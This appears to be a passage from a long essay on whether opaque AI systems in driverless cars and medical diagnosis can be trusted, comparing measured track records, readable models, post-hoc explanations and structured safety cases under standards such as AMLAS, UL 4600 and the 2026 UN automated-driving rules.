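Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good track record, but it does not require anyone to follow the system's internal steps. Its main weakness for high-risk uses is that it sets no acceptable error rate. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it gives true outputs "most of the time". A pedestrian detector that is right on 98% of photographs easily meets this definition but might still be much too dangerous to use in a car. A regulator can use the account to decide what kinds of evidence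 to collect, but must still decide how often the detector may miss a pedestrian.

### The cost of waiting for near perfection

Supporters of this view also argue that people will die if caution delays driverless cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error contributes to over 90% of crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimates how waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would affect road deaths. It compares selling the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

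The model is simple, and it does not forecast anything. As Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user supplies the assumptions:

- how much driving would grow without the cars, and how much more people would travel with them;
- how quickly ordinary cars get safer;
- when driverless cars go on sale, how fast they spread and how far;
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have.

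The model then works out the number of deaths each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | At release |
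| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Across the 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in most cases in the short term and in every case in the long term, though the long-term difference was sometimes small.

A rough calculation shows where the lives come from. The share of deaths avoided in a year is about the share of miles that driverless cars drive, multiplied by how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save

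37,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 370 lives a year.

Once they are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles, they save

37,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 26,640.

So the small advantage at release saves very few people by itself. Nearly all the benefit comes decades later, and early release is worthwhile because it makes that benefit arrive sooner.

In Courthouse News, Kalra called it sensible to allow driverless cars once they are "just moderately safer" than a human driver. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

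### Slotkin's double standard

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so the argument no longer rests only on hypothetical scenarios. In his *Noema* essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) argues that people expect machines to be flawless but accept deaths caused by human drivers as a normal part of travel.

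Slotkin begins with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. The taxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. The requests came in faster than the operators could answer them, so cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash or injury. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that those deaths did not make the news.

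Slotkin blames the well-documented illusion, shared by nearly all drivers, that they are better than average. People therefore compare a driverless car with an idealised version of themselves, and the evidence has to show that the car is safer than this imagined driver. He concludes that being safe and feeling safe are separate problems, and that the industry has made more progress on the first. He says people in medicine have spent 30 years learning to deal with the difference.

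The comparison with 115 deaths is a fair criticism of the news coverage but weak evidence of safety, because it compares a whole country's driving with one company's cars in one city. The power cut also supports the guarantee-first argument more than Slotkin acknowledges. Many cars got stuck at once because they all followed the same rule, and nobody could have learned from crash statistics on ordinary days how the operators would cope with a blackout. Slotkin can fairly answer that the cars failed as their designers intended, by stopping.

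### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Aspirin tablets contain the same molecule as they did fifty years ago, so decades of experience with aspirin are still evidence about the next tablet. A carmaker, however, may replace the software in its cars several times a year. If retraining rearranges the network internally, as Salay and colleagues warned it may, part of the old version's record no longer applies to the new one.

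Supporters can reply that software changes only when somebody changes it. A hospital can insist on a fixed version and test the next one before switching. Durán and Formanek make a related point about simulations, which researchers eventually stabilise. Fixing the version works well enough for a diagnostic tool that gets one update a year. It is harder to combine with the case for releasing cars early, which depends on the cars improving quickly. The faster a manufacturer improves its cars, the less of its record comes from the version now on the road. The manufacturer could partly make up for this by running each new version on scenes recorded in earlier driving, but it would then be relying partly on simulation instead of measured results.

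Drugs also go through randomised trials. Researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to the usual treatment, so that the two groups are alike in everything else, and then count who recovers. Most diagnostic software reaches hospitals without such a trial. London replies that this is a reason to demand trials, not explanations, and he does demand trials. The reply is sound, but it means his argument supports only a small part of what hospitals now use. His own figures on drug development also count against settling for less than a trial. Half the drugs that enter the last phase of trials fail there despite promising earlier results, which shows that good early measurements can mislead people as badly as good theories can.

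A third difference is that a doctor who prescribes lithium sees the patient again and can stop the treatment. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, discourages the use of opaque systems that act on their own, but not every medical system that lacks an explanation. Someone who shares London's view would want to test even that distinction. If a trial found that doctors who overruled a system were wrong more often than the system was, keeping the doctor in charge would harm patients.

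### Who loses when the average improves

A better average can hide worse results for one group. Suppose that 1,000 people have skin cancer, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and that doctors catch 80% of the cancers in each group, or 800 in all. A new tool catches 88% of the cancers in people with light skin and 60% in people with dark skin. The total rises to 852, but the tool misses 20 more cancers among people with dark skin than doctors did.

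Supporters of measured results reply that this calls for more measurement. Developers can report results for each group, as Kelly's second promise requires, and a hospital can restrict the tool to patients for whom it does better than doctors. This answers the objection for groups that are large enough to test and that somebody has thought to test. It does not help patients with an unusual combination of conditions, who may be too few to measure.

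The same problem affects cars, because the "average driver" includes people who are drunk or asleep. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers are careful, with a risk of 1 each, and 10 are reckless, with a risk of 10. The average risk is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 10) ÷ 100 = 1.9.

A car that is 10% safer than average has a risk of 1.71, which is 71% higher than a careful driver's risk when she drives herself. At 90% safer, the car's risk falls to 0.19, and she gains too. So a careful driver may sensibly want to wait, even if the country as a whole should not. Slotkin would point out that many people who count themselves among the 90 careful drivers belong among the 10 reckless ones. Careful drivers can also keep their own cars, and they gain when reckless drivers give theirs up. Pedestrians gain on average as well, but they cannot choose which cars they encounter.

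### What the delay estimate assumes

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster once many people use them. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect with small test fleets, a strict policy would delay them only briefly and cause few deaths. *The Enemy of Good* calls this possibility implausible, but it looks less implausible now. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads after more than 220 million miles. That is a tiny fraction of American driving, and Waymo achieved these results without selling cars to the public. Supporters can answer that those miles were on public roads, so Waymo too needed permission to drive there before anyone knew how safe its cars would become.

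Most of the estimated lives lost by waiting also result from the later start of sales rather than from slower learning, since people take decades to replace their cars. In the two published scenarios, the cars become about 90% safer by 2035 with early release and by 2040 without it, only five years later.

Public reaction could matter more, because a few terrible crashes might turn people against driverless cars. The model's listed inputs don't include a backlash, although a user could enter slower adoption by hand. Kalra conceded to RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause "the greatest loss of life over time". She said the right moment for release is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

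Her own figures give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be. Assume the worst, that it would stop driverless cars from saving anyone before 2070, and that only early release risks it. If *p* is the chance of a backlash, early release saves (1 − *p*) × 1.1 million lives on average, and late release saves 580,000. The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 0.47.

In these scenarios, early release is still the better choice unless the chance of a complete and lasting halt is nearly one in two. A backlash that only delayed the cars for some years would do less damage, so it would have to be even more likely to justify waiting.

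Some critics reject the premise that driverless cars will be safer. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* reports that Harvey Rosenfield, the group's founder, had argued a few months before the RAND study that claims of a dramatic fall in road deaths were "simply speculation", and that driverless cars would bring new dangers while they shared the road with ordinary ones. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are at least 10% safer than human drivers in real traffic on the day they go on sale. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, the 370 lives saved in the earlier calculation would become 370 extra deaths a year. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety before it came into wide use. Releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers requires a measurement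 precise enough to detect that improvement before the cars have driven most of the miles needed to make it.

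## The view that we must understand a system before relying on it

Supporters of this view think that a system can pass every fair test for a reason that no longer applies once people rely on it. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to look for pavements, because nearly everyone in its training photographs is standing on one. It would score well on similar photographs but miss a driver who has got out of a broken-down car on a motorway. More testing would reveal the flaw only if someone thought to include photographs of people on motorways. Someone who knew what the detector relied on could find the flaw without those photographs.

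The argument is strongest when using a system changes the conditions its training data came from. The test data were collected without the system in use, so more data of the same kind can't show what will happen when people use it. The standard example is the pneumonia network that London discussed.

### How a model learned that asthma protects patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk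 to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tried a program that writes what it learns as rules. Under one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule described the data correctly because asthmatics had received intensive care. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that they also tend to seek help sooner. At home, they would be at much higher risk.

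The researchers reasoned that if a less accurate program had learned this pattern, the neural network had surely learned it too. Nobody found it by looking inside the network. The researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the information about asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same wrong lesson about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

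### Why a test set would not have caught it

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 asthmatics catch pneumonia, and that 5% would die in intensive care and 20% at home. The hospital sends them all to intensive care, so its records show 50 deaths. The held-out test set comes from the same records, so a model that predicts a 5% risk looks exactly right. If the hospital trusts this prediction and sends everyone home, 200 people die instead of 50.

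A model that predicted 20%, the figure a doctor needs for this decision, would score worse on the test set. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. Data from a second hospital would not have helped if that hospital also sent its asthmatics to intensive care.

Caruana gives some support to London's point that the network was right about deaths under normal care, since his slides describe the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. But London's remedy is a clinical trial, which was one of the project's goals. If the researchers had tested the network in one, they might not have noticed the flaw until asthmatic patients died. A readable rule exposed it before the trial began. This is the best answer supporters of understanding have to those who would rely on measured results.

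### A model that doctors can read and correct

Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer kind of readable model. It has a separate graph for each of 46 facts about a patient, such as age or temperature, and the graph shows how many points each value adds to the patient's risk or takes away. Ten more charts cover pairs of facts. The model adds all the points to a baseline of about −2.2 and turns the total, *s*, into a probability of death:

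*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)).

The baseline alone gives 10%, close to the share of patients who died. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, which brings the total to −1.85 and the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one more point and raises the risk to 30%. The charts for pairs may shift these figures a little, but a doctor can check every step.

The graph for asthma wrongly showed it lowering the risk, as the old rule had. A doctor can delete or redraw that graph without changing the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate looked so odd that they checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Rates in that range had apparently all been treated as normal and entered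 as zero.

The readable model did not lose accuracy. On 4,352 held-out patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and at most 0.849 for two more complex methods. The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this set of patients, so the readable model roughly matched it.

Reading a model still takes judgement. The age graph jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, but warn that such details may be accidents of the data and that the graphs show correlations, not causes. People who read graphs can also come up with plausible explanations that are false, like the medical theories in London's examples.

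Size is another limit. The team's second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, the researchers list the terms in order of how much they affect the prediction. The list explains that one prediction well, but a doctor who reads only the top of each list could easily miss a dangerous pattern further down.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

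In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for building models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining models that they can't. She calls it a myth that understandable models must be less accurate. She says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and test results.

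One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In another example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

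Rudin suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Neither version would cause the 400 missed tumours in the earlier example, because a hospital could still use the opaque tool if it found more cancers. In practice, London and Rudin disagree mostly about how often black boxes are more accurate than readable models.

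Her evidence is weaker for images, which matter most in diagnosis and driving. She says developers can build some forms of readability into vision systems without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability is much harder to define for images. For example, the pneumonia model's 46 facts included fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung, which somebody had already read from an X-ray. A tool that reads the X-ray itself starts from pixels, and a graph of the risk added by one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

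Rudin also admits that readable models can take much more computing and expertise to build. She says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but the fields she lists, which are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, do not include driving.

### Three things called an explanation

The graphs or rules that explain a *readable model* are the same ones it uses to calculate its output. Anyone who reads them learns what the model will calculate for any patient, including kinds of patient that no test has covered.

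An *explanation produced afterwards* comes from a second procedure that leaves the network unchanged. For images, this procedure usually produces a heat map, or saliency map. The simplest kind calculates how much the network's score for "tumour" would change if each pixel were made slightly brighter on its own, and colours the pixels with the largest effect most brightly. If an image had only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, and the score were 3*a* + 0.1*b*, the map would show the first pixel brightly and the second faintly.

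A heat map can show a doctor which parts of a scan affected the score, but not how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

Developers can also train a simple model to imitate the network. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, or nobody would need the original. If the simple model agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong about the network in the other 10% of cases, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the simple model may use different facts to reach the same answer.

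An *account of the internal workings* describes what the parts of a network do. Explaining why training works is a separate problem. To build an account, researchers record which units respond to which inputs and form a hypothesis, for example that one group of units detects the edge of a tumour. They then switch the group off and see whether the output changes as they predicted. A complete account would let engineers predict the network's behaviour on new cases without making it less accurate. Researchers have produced partial accounts, but no complete account of a network large enough to read scans or drive cars.

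### Heat maps that ignore the network

A heat map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether heat maps do change.

The researchers first replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The simplest heat maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Two other methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled. With some other methods, the numbers behind the map changed, but a person could still make out the bird in the original photograph.

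In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks, which memorised the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and learns nothing from data, and found them strikingly similar. A radiologist might therefore see a convincing outline around a tumour without learning why the network reported one.

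*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the 2018 tests depend on which images the researchers use. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for a trained one. The method may therefore be better than the 2018 tests suggested. But nobody knows what a correct heat map looks like, so a method that passes these tests may still mislead.

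In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods could not justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, which is close to London's position.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes

An imperfect explanation might still be useful if it warned doctors when the system was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, that tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was meant to judge two cases alone, three with advice from a normal AI model and three with advice from one the researchers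 had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to bad advice, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of about 7 points. The result is still discouraging because most of the loss remained even though the explanations showed clinicians that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

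These results date from 2022 and 2023, and the clinicians were judging written cases, not treating patients. Other experiments have also found little benefit. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. When they also saw a heat map, it reached 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

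In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice strongly influenced the drug doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness had no relation to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. Hospitals should therefore be wary of surveys in which clinicians say they find explanations helpful.

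*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* offers some evidence that explanations do help, but the advice in that study was always correct. Explanations that make doctors more willing to follow good advice could do harm when the advice is wrong.

### Finding the cause of one crash

After a crash, engineers have to answer the narrower question of which things in the scene caused it. Researchers at King's College London and Rice University addressed this question in 2026 using the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular past event rather than general tendencies. A simpler test, which counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it, fails in some cases. For example, if two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match alone would have burned it down, then by that test neither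 match caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned if one of them had not been dropped.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 32 simulated crashes of a car that a neural network steered round a track with obstacles. They removed some obstacles, ran the simulation again, and checked whether the car still crashed into the same obstacle. The explanation is the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash, and it can't include obstacles the car had not yet seen. On tracks with 15 obstacles, the typical explanation contained three.

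Checking every set takes too long, because ten visible obstacles already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. The researchers removed obstacles at random a few hundred times to estimate which ones mattered most, and tried those first. With 15 obstacles, this cut the median number of simulations from 1,152 to 399. For explanations of the smallest size, the saving was about threefold, not the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the university's announcement, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026). With six obstacles, the method took longer than checking every set.

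A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, October 2026), also considers how far obstacles must move to prevent the crash. In one example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash. Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so the earlier method gave all five the same score. The new method scores each obstacle as 1 ÷ (1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that avoids the crash. Obstacle 8 scores 0.90 because a slight change is enough, obstacle 9 scores 0.66 and obstacle 7 scores 0.55. The other two score below 0.4. Across two driving simulators, searches using this ranking needed fewer simulations to find explanations than searches using the earlier one.

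The method treats the network as a black box, so its results are explanations produced afterwards. They are more trustworthy than heat maps because the researchers check each one by running the car again. A carmaker could use them to build new tests around the same three obstacles, but could not learn from them why the network steered badly there or whether it would also steer badly among parked vans. The method also requires everything except the obstacles to stay the same. Engineers can't replay a real crash exactly, so they would need a very good simulation of it.

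### What understanding adds to a good record

A good record shows how often a system was right under the conditions in which the data were collected. Someone who understands the system can also tell which of those conditions it depends on. Suppose a hospital stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Doctors could not tell from the pneumonia model's past results that its predictions were about to fail, but a doctor who had read the asthma graph would know which predictions to distrust and could correct them before anyone died.

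Understanding a system also helps engineers judge a repair. If a carmaker retrains its detector after an accident and the new version passes the old tests, that version may have learned to recognise pedestrians better, or it may have learned only the scene of that accident. Engineers can tell which from test records only after the car has met enough similar scenes, whereas they could tell before the update reaches any car if they knew what the network now responds to.

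Understanding how a model works is not enough to know how often it will fail, however. Caruana and colleagues could read every graph in their model but still had to test it on thousands of held-out patients to measure its accuracy. A regulator could reasonably ask for both an explanation and test results when a readable model exists, as it does for many predictions from patient records. Nobody can yet fully explain how the networks that read scans or drive cars work, so a regulator that insisted on a full explanation would have to refuse them all.

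## The view that safety should be argued in a safety case

Safety engineers rarely expect one kind of evidence to settle whether a system is safe. The carmaker can prove that the car stops in time on the wet road if the detector reports everyone within 30 metres, but it needs tests to find out how often the detector misses someone. Its engineers can't apply those results to a motorway unless they know whether the network relies on pavements to detect people.

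A safety case combines the proof, the test results and the partial explanation in one written argument. The developer states how each item supports the conclusion, and people who did not build the system look for flaws in the argument.

British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants. They extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue for the most advanced general-purpose models.

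### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector reports pedestrians at night". *Evidence* is a record that other people can inspect, such as a proof, a test report or a list of crashes. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers easily leave it out, because the link between a good test result and safety seems obvious to them.

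A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail. Suppose the evidence for the claim about night driving is a test on 5,000 night photographs. A critic could attack it in several ways:

- She could find a pedestrian whom the detector misses at night, which counts directly against the claim.
- She could show that the people who labelled the photographs overlooked pedestrians in the darkest ones, which makes the test result unreliable.
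- She could accept the result but point out that every photograph shows a street with lamps, so it does not support a claim about unlit roads.

A reviewer who only checks the figures in the test report will not notice the missing unlit roads, because every figure is correct.

The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim, such as one limited to lit streets. If the developer can't answer it, the defeater stays in the case as a recorded doubt, and whoever approves the system must decide whether to accept the risk.

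### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

The carmaker's top claim might be that its detector is safe enough for a car that drives itself in one city, by day, without snow, at up to 15 metres per second. It might define "safe enough" as missing at most one in 10,000 of the people who come within 30 metres of the car in its lane, and it would have to defend this figure too.

They support the top claim with four sub-claims. All the figures are invented.

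| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater, and the answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the photographs represent the people and streets the car will meet | Counts of photographs by district, weather, clothing and age | Labellers may have overlooked people in shadow. A laser scanner recorded the same scenes, and staff checked every disagreement |
| Performance: the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss | Engineers may have tuned the detector to these recordings. A separate team kept them secret until the final test |
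| Conditions of use: the car drives itself only where and when the claim applies | Tests of the map limits, the speed limit, and the light and snow sensors | Snow may start during a trip. The car checks continuously, and slows down and parks |
| Monitoring: the maker will notice new kinds of miss and act on them | Trials in which software compares the camera with the laser scanner and reports disagreements | Staff may ignore the reports. A named manager must review them daily and can withdraw the cars |

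The 30,000 encounters come from a short calculation. If the detector really missed one person in 10,000, the chance of a clean run would be

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

A detector with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to complete the run without a miss. The makers can therefore be about 95% confident in the sub-claim, provided the encounters are independent and resemble future ones.

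Suppose a reviewer asks about people lying in the road after a fall. If they make up one encounter in 100,000, the test recordings probably contain none. Even if the detector missed every one of them, its misses would rise by only 0.1 per 10,000 people, so the sub-claim on performance could still be true. Monitoring may not reveal the problem either, because the laser scanner's software ignores low objects so that the car doesn't brake for litter.

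The table contains no evidence that rebuts this defeater. The makers could run tests with dummies on the ground, or have the car stop for any low object above a certain size, though this would cause more needless stops. Otherwise they must record the doubt and ask the regulator to accept it. Reporting only the miss rate would have hidden the problem.

### The York method, stage by stage

In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building this kind of case, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). At each stage, engineers do the work, record it, and complete a template argument that uses the records as evidence. They return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The guidance's example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

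1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the component, its surroundings and the safety requirement that the rest of the car places on it. In the example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into requirements for the model. Some concern performance, such as how accurately it must locate a person in the image. Others concern robustness, such as working in different light and whatever the person's pose.
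3. **Data.** They state what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explain any gaps. They then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Model learning.** They choose a type of model, train it, record the reasons for their choices and check it on the developers' test set.
5. **Verification.** People with enough independence from the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen. They may also use formal verification.
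6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and test it as part of the whole system. They also plan how the system will cope with wrong outputs and with conditions that differ from those they assumed.

The second stage is the hardest to defend for a perception task because it raises the specification problem again. Engineers have to explain why a certain accuracy on images is enough to keep people on the crossing safe. AMLAS has no formula for this, but it requires engineers to write down their answer so that a reviewer can challenge it.

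Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied the full AMLAS method to SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and published the complete safety case. SMIRK ran only in a simulator, under a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions. The work is good evidence that a team can complete the method, but it can't show how well the method protects people on real streets.

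### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

AMLAS deals with one learned component. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, including its sensors, maintenance, and interactions with passengers and other road users. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes. Developers must always address some of these items, and can omit others if they justify it. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the safety case.

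UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. The carmaker could count misses per 10,000 encounters once the car is in use. If the count rose above one, the claim about performance would be false, and the carmaker would have to correct the car or the safety case. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the organisation can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and manage the datasets throughout their life. They must also analyse how errors could cause harm, test the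 component and plan how to monitor it in use. An assurance argument then connects the results to the requirements. The specification doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector.

### How Waymo structures its case

Francesca Favaro and colleagues at Waymo described the company's approach in 2023. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and they divide the hazards that threaten this claim into three groups. *Architectural* hazards come from the vehicle's equipment and software, such as a failed sensor. *Behavioural* hazards come from how the car drives, such as pulling out too close to a cyclist. *In-service operational* hazards come from running the taxi service. The San Francisco power cut fits best in this last group because the remote operators could not keep up.

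For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and collects evidence that a new release meets them. It predicts the risk before release, then compares the prediction with what happens on the road and revises the case. Reviewers first check whether the criteria are sufficient to support the top claim, then whether the methods that produced the evidence are reliable. For example, a low predicted crash rate is weak evidence if the simulator behind it models cyclists badly.

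Waymo has published this method but not the complete case. Outsiders can study its crash figures and recalls, but they can't examine most of the internal evidence or see which objections its reviewers raised. The public therefore has to rely on regulators to review the case, and few have had the legal power to demand a safety case.

### The UN rules of June 2026

New international rules will give some regulators that power. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 applies where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, as in the European Union, Japan and South Korea. An approval in one participating country is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate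 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and each member decides whether to write it into national law.

Both apply to systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, even if a person must be ready to take over when asked. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

Manufacturers must first have a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures they use to control risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the January 2026 draft by the American law firm Sidley, explains that the system must cover development, production and use on the road, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. These audits examine how the company works, so an auditor might ask who can stop a release and whether anyone has done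 so.

The manufacturer of an automated driving system must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It must describe the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic the system can handle. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the case under UN Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global technical regulation (GTR).

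Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible. If a simulated road is less slippery than the real one, safe stops in simulation are only weak evidence that the vehicle will stop safely in practice. Regulators assess the simulation tools and can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Each car must also carry a recorder for safety data. Regulators can then compare the claims in the safety case with events on the road. Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI, which should help ensure that the approved safety case still describes the software in the cars.

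#### Why there are few pass/fail tests

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records his remarks on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A fixed test suits automated driving less well than it suits brakes, where a stop from the same speed on the same surface measures the same thing in every car. Driving software that passes 50 standard scenes might fail when a parked van hides a pedestrian for a second longer than in the test, and manufacturers could tune their software to the 50 scenes. A motorway system and a city taxi also need different tests.

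Draft guidance from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), applies similar reasoning to whether a manufacturer has tested enough situations. Assessors can consider the operating environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but none of these is sufficient alone. Assessors may also run confirmatory tests on the road or in simulation, with scenarios that depend on the system and its safety case. If the car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show before approval that it has dealt with any part the system played.

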